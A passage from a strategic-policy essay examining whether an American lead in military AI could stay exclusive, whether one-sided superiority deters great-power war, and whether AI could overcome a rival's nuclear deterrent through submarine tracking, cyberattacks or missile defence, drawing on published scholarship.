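Published research is also hard to restrict. According to CIW, China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, so an American ban on publication would leave much of the literature untouched. Ideas also spread through blog posts, conversations and people changing jobs. Suppliers sell training data to the leading labs at a premium first and to everyone later, so a lab that waits a few months can buy the same data for less. But the United States benefits from the movement of people. Of 100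 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. If security rules drove such researchers out, they would take their knowledge to China.

Open-weight models make exclusive control harder still, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large service that directs users' requests to different models. Iran or Russia can therefore obtain a capable general model without stealing one. They would still need suitable data, sensors and weapons to turn it into a military system.

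Washington can't stop Chinese companies from publishing their models' weights, but Beijing can, and it is considering limits. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on some measure. By late October, no released Chinese model had passed the training threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold.

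The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises easier licensing for other open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). It is stricter about military uses. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists high-performance AI agents for defence systems among the technologies that China would ban from export. Until the rules are final, companies must register any export of the listed technologies. China seems to want exclusive control of some military AI too, while continuing to spread its general models. If it later refused licences for the largest open models, other countries would lose a free source of advanced AI. Chinese companies would also suffer, because openness has won them trust and users around the world, as ChinaTalk points out.

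### Smuggled and rented chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but with large exceptions. In late 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not the newest. There is also evidence of smuggling, but The Straits Times reports that nobody knows the scale.

If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives the United States a 13-month lead, as IFP's figures suggest, each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. By this rough estimate, smuggling enough chips to double China's computing power would cut the American lead by about three months. The United States could also give up a good deal of computing power and still stay ahead.

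Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries' data centres. A US rule published on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them from doing this on a large scale. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that amount to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, which is typical in training, 750 of these chips would take about two years to perform the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used in the largest Chinese training runs so far.

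The rule counts linked data centres together, but a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected ones, which would be more useful for running models than for training them. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt. Most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company whose supplier files regular reports. The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a broader system of worldwide controls that the government never enforced.

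Early signs suggest that tighter controls on rented chips work. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia have capacity to spare. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which will take time but would eventually make it less dependent on Nvidia. Qian argues that China's abundant electricity does not solve the problem, because an AI lab cannot use the power without enough chips and memory.

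### Captured and copied drones

A drone that has to work while an enemy jams its radio must carry its AI model on board, so an enemy who recovers the wreck may get the model too. Encryption and self-erasing memory can protect the software, but the airframe and motors are easy to study. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and built aircraft modelled on it. The United States later based a cheap attack drone, LUCAS, on Iran's Shahed.

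People also carry the necessary skills from one war to another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Later reports claimed that people linked to the cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly attack drones. The growth in attacks came before those reports, and the case involves the spread of human skill rather than AI, but it illustrates how little a small armed group needs to copy a cheap weapon. Kempkey and colleagues also describe a working exchange of military knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so a drone captured by one of them could help the others.

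The United States and its allies are poorly placed to monopolise small drones because China makes most of the world's commercial ones and many of their parts. Akin reports that China imposed new or revised export controls on drone-related items on 18 November 2026. China has more power than the United States to withhold supplies in this market.

### What the allies can hold, and for how long

The United States and its allies have the best chance of keeping things that are large, complicated or secret from the start. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a rival would have to reproduce the work of hundreds of suppliers to build its own. Large data centres are too big to steal. Classified data, such as recordings of a rival's submarines, can remain exclusive for years, because competitors can't buy it or extract it from a commercial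 model that was never trained on it. Ideas, small models and cheap drones are much harder to keep, since one person can carry any of them across a border.

Even a lasting lead would not give the allies lasting control of any one capability. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek's R1 came out 22 months later, took about a fifth as many operations to train, and scored higher on Epoch AI's index. American labs had better models by then, but anyone could download R1. If this pattern holds for battlefield AI, the project would have to keep producing new advantages as the old ones spread.

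The value of those advantages would depend on how well armed forces used them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or requires armed forces to reorganise. Britain built the first true aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers better. Horowitz applied the argument to AI in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He expected commercial AI to spread quickly and bring little benefit to whoever had it first, while AI developed only for military use could give its owner a longer advantage.

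Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In his account, countries rise by spreading a general technology through many industries, which takes a large supply of ordinary engineers. Before 1914 Germany led in new fields such as synthetic dyes, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it applied machine tools more widely.

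Suppose that American models are seven months ahead, but the American armed forces take two years to put a new model into service and the Chinese armed forces take one. Chinese units would then be using models five months more advanced than the American ones. The one- and two-year delays are invented, and there is no good public measure of which side adopts AI faster. Qian warns that people who think China has the advantage often mistake its stated ambitions for achievements.

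Horowitz's and Ding's arguments fit battlefield AI better than superintelligence. Officers have to learn when to trust targeting software, and commanders have to change how they plan, so a force with slightly older software could easily be more effective. A superintelligent system might do much of that work itself, redesigning procedures and writing the software that connects it to existing weapons, in which case being first would matter far more.

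## Does one side's military superiority prevent great-power war?

A military lead can help deter an attack on a particular place, but there is only weak evidence that one side's overall superiority prevents war between great powers. Scholars disagree about why there has been no world war since 1945. Some credit the nuclear weapons that both sides had, and others credit the memory of World War II. Karp and Zamiska's case for superiority depends on a different explanation, American dominance, which also has critics.

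### What deterrence requires

To deter an attack, a defender needs the ability to stop or hurt the attacker, a credible threat to use it, and a way to make both known in time. In August 1990, American forces were far stronger than Iraq's, but the United States had never clearly said it would fight for Kuwait, and Iraq invaded.

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that Thomas Schelling, whom Karp cites on the power to hurt, also thought threats had to come with assurances. An adversary has to believe that it will suffer if it attacks and that nobody will attack it if it holds back. Overwhelming superiority makes the threat more credible, but it also makes it harder for the adversary to believe that it will be safe if it holds back.

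The best evidence in Karp's favour is *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study for the US Army (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018). It examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect another country's territory. Deterrence succeeded in 24 cases and failed in 11, and four were still unresolved. It never failed where the United States and its allies had a clear advantage in local forces.

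But deterrence also never failed where the United States was entirely clear about what it would defend and how, or where the aggressor had little motive to attack. Some of the successes may therefore involve states that never meant to attack. Mazarr and colleagues also measured local advantage, meaning forces near the threatened place, which is different from having a better AI model in a Virginia data centre.

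In nine of the 11 failures, the aggressor was highly motivated. Aggressors seem to act more often from desperation than from opportunism, and some do not need to win. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting victory because it saw value in going to war itself. Military superiority works best against opportunists, but it could make a desperate government more desperate.

Battlefield AI would deter attacks mostly by denial, which means making them less likely to succeed. An invasion by sea, for example, would be less likely to succeed against software that finds landing craft quickly and drones cheap enough to send against all of them. AI could also help to punish an attacker by choosing targets in its power grid or its leadership. But the damage would be far less than that of a nuclear attack, and a nuclear-armed attacker could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

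An attacker can also dismiss a threat of denial more easily than a threat of punishment. Denial depends on a forecast about a battle, so an optimistic general can promise to jam the defender's drones, but no general can promise that a city will survive a hydrogen bomb. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which weak defenders rely on punishment, evenly matched ones on denial, and superior ones on both. If the model is right, AI that strengthens denial would matter most where the two sides are closely matched, as they may be around Taiwan.

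### The display problem

A capability can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a rival that understands a software advantage can often counter it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this problem with the example of submarine tracking. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because the Soviet Union could respond by making them quieter. The ability therefore deterred nobody. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States lost much of the ability and took years to recover some of it.

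A government with such a capability can hide it, demonstrate it, or announce it without proof. An announcement reveals little, but the other side may not believe it. Green and Long suggest basing the choice on whether the capability is unique and how easily the adversary could respond. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The United States apparently never hinted at it, because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly cheaply. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration openly used intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about an airliner it had shot down. Other sources could replace the intercepts, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications.

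A way into an air defence network's software resembles CANOPY WING, since the network's owner could close it soon after learning of it. Ten thousand drones in a warehouse are safer to reveal, because rivals can't eliminate them just by learning that they exist. But cheap drones are also among the hardest military technologies to keep from rivals, and most other parts of an AI lead that are safe to reveal also spread easily.

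Deception could partly solve this problem. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how they worked. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. An AI project that improved quickly might also demonstrate older software while keeping its latest version secret. The rival would then have to estimate the project's hidden capabilities from what it had seen, and it might attack if it underestimated them or panic if it overestimated them.

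Inspectors could do little to correct such a guess. As Fujimoto and Benz recall in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors once measured neutrons to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical, but they would have nothing comparable to measure in AI.

States do sometimes reveal secret weapons during a crisis. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, lists three reasons for doing so: to avoid using force, to lower the risks of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. By then, though, the other government may have made public threats of its own that it cannot easily take back.

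### What kept the peace after 1945?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis popularised the phrase "the long peace" in a 1986 essay. As E-International Relations notes, he meant stability between the superpowers, and he knew how many people had died in smaller wars. He attributed this stability to several causes, including nuclear weapons, the simplicity of a world with two superpowers, unwritten rules about spheres of influence, and satellites that let each side count the other's missiles. Satellites would not help with AI, since they cannot count software.

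It is not even certain that the peace was unusual. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, looked at pairs of major powers from 1816 to 2000. They asked how many of the years that each pair spent at peace began a peace of at least 42 years, the length of the Cold War as they date it. About a third did. (Their table credits Britain and Japan with 40 such periods in a span of ten years, which is impossible, but removing the entry only lowers the share from 33 to 32 percent.)

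So a long peace between two particular powers is fairly ordinary, but peace among all of them at once is rarer. Siverson and Ward quote the political scientist Jack Levy's estimate, based on the previous five centuries, that the leading states had about a 0.5 percent chance of avoiding war for 44 years. Siverson and Ward reply that there were fewer pairs of major powers that could fight each other after 1947, about 12 on average compared with 20 between 1871 and 1913.

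American, British and French troops fought Chinese troops in Korea, and the standard dataset counts China as a major power from 1950. As of 2026, it has been 81 years since the last great-power war, or 73 if Korea counts. Palantir overstates this as nearly a century.

In 1988 the political scientist John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the world would have looked much the same without the bomb. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who remembered it wanted another. The two countries able to start a new world war had gained from the last one. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over open conquest. Even without nuclear weapons, Stalin would have had to fear American industry, which had sent him more than 400,000 trucks while equipping America's own forces. If the Red Army had overrun Western Europe, the United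 States, protected by two oceans, could have mobilised and worn it down.

This is persuasive about the late 1940s, when the American arsenal was tiny, but less so about later decades. The memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second, and Mueller has to explain this by saying that Germany and Japan were dissatisfied powers. Today's great powers are not all satisfied, and almost nobody who fought in the Second World War is still alive, whereas the hydrogen bomb still frightens people who have never seen a war.

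Statistical studies have not settled the question. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states year by year and found that the odds of war were much lower when both had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely than usual when only one did.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the question with different statistical methods and found no significant reduction in war between nuclear-armed states. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight. Estimates that extreme tend to appear when a category contains too few wars to constrain them. The clearest example of a war between two nuclear-armed states is the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, and one case can't support a precise estimate in either direction.

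Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but not more war, between two states when only one had nuclear weapons. They think this is because states take on wider interests after they acquire the bomb. Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, shows that this finding depends heavily on including every pair of states in the world, even those with no reason to fight, and on pooling them all in one model. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly, for example by arming opposite sides in someone else's war.

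Karp argues that AI will shape international politics in this century as the atomic bomb did in the last, and that a durable peace often depends on a credible threat of war. Mueller argues that the bomb did little to keep the peace. If he is right, its history gives no reason to expect more from AI. If he is wrong, the evidence that the bomb kept the peace still comes mostly from periods when both sides had it, whereas Karp and Zamiska want only one side to have the best AI.

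The closest nuclear parallel to one side's superiority in military AI is a pair of states in which only one has nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus found more war in such pairs, Bell and Miller found more minor conflict, and neither found that these pairs were more peaceful. The parallel is loose, because nuclear-armed states tend to be powerful countries that get into many disputes anyway. Still, these findings don't support the claim that a weapon only one side has prevents war, even if it helps its owner win crises.

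### Does a dominant power keep the peace?

American dominance after the Cold War is a better precedent for the project than the atomic bomb. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), by the political scientist William Wohlforth, makes the classic argument that such dominance keeps the peace. Great powers have often fought over which of them should lead, or because each thought it could win. When one state is too strong for any plausible coalition to match, no other state can seriously contest its leadership or easily misjudge who would win a war. Wohlforth also thought America's lead would last, partly because of geography. A country in Europe or Asia that armed itself against the distant United States would first alarm its neighbours, who would then combine against it.

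Kenneth Waltz expected other states to balance against a dominant state by arming themselves or forming alliances. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he called unipolarity the least durable international arrangement because a dominant state tends to take on too many tasks abroad, and because weaker states worry about how it will behave later even if it behaves well now. Waltz admitted that his theory could not predict when the balancing would happen, which makes it difficult to refute. China's military growth and its partnership with Russia roughly fit his prediction, but China would probably have bought a larger navy anyway as it grew richer.

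Nuno Monteiro accepted that unipolarity prevents war between great powers, if only because there is just one of them, but denied that it is peaceful. In *Unrest Assured* (2011) he calculated that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Those two decades made up less than 10 percent of American history but more than 25 percent of the time the country had spent at war. Its opponents, Iraq (twice), Serbia and Afghanistan, were much weaker states. Monteiro argued that such wars occur because a weak state at odds with the only superpower has no other great power to protect it. The weak state may therefore resist or seek nuclear weapons, and little stops the superpower from attacking.

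Counting years makes the record look worse than counting wars would, because 11 of the 13 years come from the long campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq after the September 2001 attacks. A different president might have ended those campaigns sooner, but no country could have fought them so far from home without enormous military superiority.

Fighting weak states instead of great powers still risks great-power war, because these conflicts can draw in great powers on opposite sides. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. No Cold War proxy war grew into a direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely worked.

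The period since 1991 is too short, and too much else was going on, to show that American dominance kept the great powers at peace. International Policy Digest observes that three decades of unipolarity passed without a great-power war, so the balance between the superpowers cannot have been the only cause of the long peace. The four decades before 1991 likewise show that peace did not require a single dominant power, and nuclear weapons were present in both periods. Mueller (2020) rejects the idea of a Pax Americana altogether and credits a growing aversion to war.

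Predictions based on the number of great powers have a mixed record too. In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) warned that major crises and wars would become much more likely in Europe if the Cold War order gave way to one with several powers. Yugoslavia and Ukraine have since had major wars, but the great powers of Western Europe have not fought one another. American troops stayed in Europe, however, so this isn't a clean test of his prediction.

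Even if Wohlforth is right, his argument concerns a lead that already exists and that nobody thinks worth challenging, like the one the United States had in 1999. The project would have to build such a lead over China, a nuclear power with a huge industrial base and AI models a few months behind America's. While the United States was trying, each side could reasonably believe that it might win, a condition Wohlforth thought unipolarity removed.

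Monteiro's later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), gives another reason to doubt that military superiority prevents great-power war. He argues that rising powers can tolerate a dominant state if their nuclear weapons guarantee their survival and the dominant state lets their economies grow. Denying China advanced chips already strains the economic condition, and an AI system that threatened China's nuclear forces would remove its guarantee of survival.

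### Weapons that are easier to use

Nuclear weapons deter partly because using them would be a disaster for everyone, including the user. A leader with accurate, cheap weapons that put few of the country's own soldiers at risk has less reason to hesitate. According to Mueller, the people who started the two world wars did not want long wars of attrition and thought they could avoid them. If software makes a short war seem likely, governments could make the same mistake, particularly the one that owns the software.

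Palantir's manifesto also partly recognizes that wars are easier to start when other people have to fight them. It suggests moving away from an all-volunteer army and fighting the next war only if everyone shares the risk. Fortune (2026) quotes Karp and Zamiska's complaint that political elites have "enlisted others to fight their wars abroad". But an army of drones would expose even fewer citizens to danger than a volunteer army does, so the company's products work against its proposal.

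The fear that a conventional war might turn nuclear should still restrain nuclear powers, though how much may depend on how stable the nuclear balance is. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when each side has reason to fear a nuclear first strike. If the model is right, a stable nuclear balance makes conventional war more likely, and states would be most tempted to use AI weapons under those conditions. Making the balance less stable would reduce that temptation but raise the risk of nuclear war.

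Supporters of the project can reply that threats are more credible when they involve weapons a government might actually use. Few people believe that an American president would risk Los Angeles over a small island, but many would believe that the president might send drones. This is an advantage, though a government may have to use the weapons before others take its threats seriously. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) studied threats between language models playing leaders in simulated crises. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level moves, and the few successes came from models that had already carried out threats. Language models have no cities to lose, so this is weak evidence about human leaders, but it would matter if those leaders relied on such models for advice.

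A better reply draws on *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article in which the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states can protect themselves without threatening others when defending is easier than attacking and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Cheap drones may help meet the first condition. An attacker has to gather its forces and move in the open, while a defender can wait under cover. In Ukraine, drones have inflicted heavy losses on both armies when they advance. An invasion fleet bound for Taiwan would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of open water within reach of thousands of drones.

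Drones do less to meet Jervis's second condition, that defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, because swarms that guard an island can also raid a rival's ports. Their range gives some indication of their purpose, since a short-range drone based in Taiwan can threaten a fleet in the strait but not Beijing. Short-range drones would also do little against a blockade that China enforced from farther out.

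Denial of this kind can work without exclusive control of the technology. If Taiwan and China both have large numbers of short-range drones, each becomes harder to invade. Taiwan would need enough drones on the island before a crisis and a supply of parts that does not depend on Chinese factories.

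## Could AI overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent?

AI could probably weaken a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate, but it is unlikely to remove that ability with the near-certainty that a disarming strike would need. The main exception would be a sudden breakthrough that the rival failed to notice. Whether the project could give one side dominance depends on whether AI can overcome the nuclear deterrent, because a lead in every other kind of weapon gives only limited power over a rival that can still retaliate.

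### The ceiling

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND, the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to explain why superior power has limits against a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up. The example is somewhat weak evidence, because nobody invaded North Korea in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test.

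Russia is a better example. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed it in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage on any issue that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

Fearon compares great-power wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares contests between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state with better drones might still take a disputed island from a nuclear rival that cared little about it, but it couldn't safely march on the rival's capital.

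*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, while a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at its mercy. If Fearon is right, subnuclear dominance would be worth little against China or Russia on the matters they care about most. The paper treats a strategic monopoly as possible. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably disarm a nuclear rival, and he argues in *Situational Awareness* that better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines.

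To escape retaliation, an attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before launch, stop the order to launch them, or shoot them down. In practice it would probably have to do all three.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has N launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is p to the power N, and the expected number of survivors is N × (1 − p).

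| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 | about 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 98% |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying any given launcher will therefore probably fail to destroy all of a force of 100. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100, it would have to fail against no more than about one launcher in 2,000. The probability p of destroying a given launcher also depends on several steps. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding a launcher and a 99 percent chance of hitting it once found, p is about 98 percent, and the chance of destroying all 100 falls to 13 percent.

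Missile silos cannot be hidden, so destroying them depends mainly on accuracy, which has improved greatly. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If misses are independent, two such warheads have a 99 percent chance and three have 99.9 percent. Firing three at each of 200 silos would take 600 warheads and have about an 82 percent chance of destroying them all.

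Attackers once avoided using many warheads on one target, because the first explosions could destroy the warheads that followed. According to Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, better accuracy has greatly reduced that problem. Better accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, so halving the typical miss distance lets a warhead with an eighth of the yield destroy the same target. Smaller warheads could kill fewer civilians, which might make a strike easier for a leader to order.

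Lieber and Press think powerful countries can still protect the arsenals they rely on for deterrence, while weaker ones will struggle to. Carr and MacDonald, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in 2018 that improving technology does not by itself prove a new era has begun, and that the policy conclusions needed much stronger evidence.

The formula also assumes that each success or failure is independent, which is doubtful. Suppose p is still 99 percent for each of 100 launchers, but one tracking method finds either all of them or none. The chance of destroying all 100 then rises from 37 to 99 percent. The expected number of survivors is still one, but this now averages a 99 percent chance that none survive with a 1 percent chance that all 100 do.

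A shared weakness can also save the defender. An attacker might calculate a 90 percent chance of complete success but overlook a 20 percent chance that a decoy will fool its tracking system. The true chance of success would then be about 72 percent. Extra warheads could never raise it above 80 percent, because they can make up for random misses but not for aiming at the wrong place.

Leaders might not insist on destroying a rival's entire arsenal. Winter-Levy explains that most academic specialists see little use in destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal, since the rest would still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. It is, but a president would have to want something badly to accept the loss of two cities for it. Damage limitation matters more if war already seems unavoidable.

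### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Low-frequency sound travels far, but modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect wakes on the surface. Pimpale (2026) says in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that satellites firing pulses of light into the water could also detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines continuously.

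Winter-Levy doubts that such a system would be reliable. Underwater drones have limited endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances, and many of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

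History gives some reason for caution about that forecast. The United States succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines, as Green and Long describe, in large part because many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Press says that at times the United States was trailing every Soviet submarine on patrol, and that Moscow often did not know how vulnerable it was. A submarine fleet can therefore change from the safest part of an arsenal to the most exposed without any outward sign.

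Because there are fewer submarines than land-based missiles, an attacker with the same chance of destroying each one would also be more likely to destroy all the submarines. With a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines at sea, it would destroy all 12 about 54 percent of the time. Submarines are safe because they are hard to find. However, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

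China and Russia also put missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. AI is well suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. An attacker can bombard the whole area where a truck might be, so it doesn't need the truck's exact location. Better analysis would shrink the area it has to bombard.

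But the remedies are cheap. Lalwani mentions covering roads with netting and building decoys, and a state could also make its trucks drive faster. None of this requires an AI model as good as the attacker's. The Modern War Institute adds that AI could also help the state hiding its weapons, for example by running underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that combining all the sensor data may be computationally intractable even for superintelligence. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Press replies that such sceptics tend to judge each sensor alone, whereas real hunters combine many sensors with years of watching a rival's habits in peacetime. Press is right about the method, but it worked against Soviet crews who were slow to adapt. A country that expects AI surveillance has more reason to change its habits often.

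### Disabling the command system

A cyberattack might leave the missiles intact but prevent anyone from ordering their launch. This is the hardest route to assess, because governments keep both the defences and the weaknesses secret. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that AI could hack a rival's warning system outright, but he thinks it might confuse or delay the system, because Anthropic's Mythos model has found flaws in other software.

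A complete shutdown would require much more. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Fearon suggests isolating nuclear systems more rigorously from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the target might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack.

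Even a successful cyberattack would mostly delay retaliation, since engineers could eventually restore communications, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the government. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if a strike kills the leadership or cuts its communications.

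### Missile defence

If a first strike has destroyed most of a rival's missiles, a missile defence system has to stop only the rest, which Press calls mopping up. If the strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 single-missile launchers, the chance that no missile survives is 37 percent. Adding a defence that stops nine out of ten surviving missiles raises the chance that none gets through to about 90 percent. Press reports that new American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as older ones, so a few ships can protect a much larger area.

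But stopping nine out of ten is very difficult. Missiles travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, and one fired between the United States and Russia or China would arrive in less than 30 minutes. Decoys can imitate the warheads' heat and radar signatures, and they cost less than the interceptors a defender wastes on them. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

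Pimpale makes the best case that AI could change these economics. He argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defence is hopeless. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender could afford to build too many for the attacker to overwhelm.

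That example assumes a hundredfold cost reduction. The tenfold reduction Pimpale forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. His evidence from two American launch companies supports a smaller reduction. Research and administration make up between 49 and 69 percent of their spending, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI made all of that work free. Automating some production work would save more, and he expects larger savings in defence contracts. But a cost advantage also depends on the rival missing out on these savings, and China's lag in AI is short compared with a decade-long construction programme.

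A state that can't get its missiles past a rival's defenses can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields. These alternatives make a perfect missile defense less useful, but it would be extremely dangerous for governments to hide nuclear weapons in one another's cities.

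### Who could adapt faster?

Cheap countermeasures would help a threatened state only if it had time to use them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI advanced quickly enough, a rival might be vulnerable for months or years before it caught up.

Major changes to nuclear forces are slow. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), notes that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take about ten years. Generous, Cook and Pruet also doubt that the United States could always modify its existing weapons to fix weaknesses that AI discovered. They would rather it prepared many different means of retaliation, including some that it developed but never deployed, though they admit that this could start an arms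 race.

The attacker would face delays too. Putting thousands of radar satellites into orbit or filling an ocean with sensors would take time, and the rival would see much of the work. Software that finds launchers in data the attacker already collects is more worrying, because it could improve quickly without any visible sign, and the rival might never know that it needed new decoys.

Even then, a leader would have to trust the software. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. Nobody could fully test the system, and one mistake could lead to the loss of several cities. Blackmail would be hard too, since revealing the capability would help the rival counter it. These difficulties make a calculated first strike much less attractive, though they would not protect a country from a reckless leader.

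### When a state only fears disarmament

A state can act as if its nuclear deterrent is vulnerable even when it isn't. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as progress itself, affect the nuclear risks that countries take with AI. For example, Chinese leaders can't test whether the United States has used AI to locate their submarines, and Washington couldn't easily prove that it hasn't.

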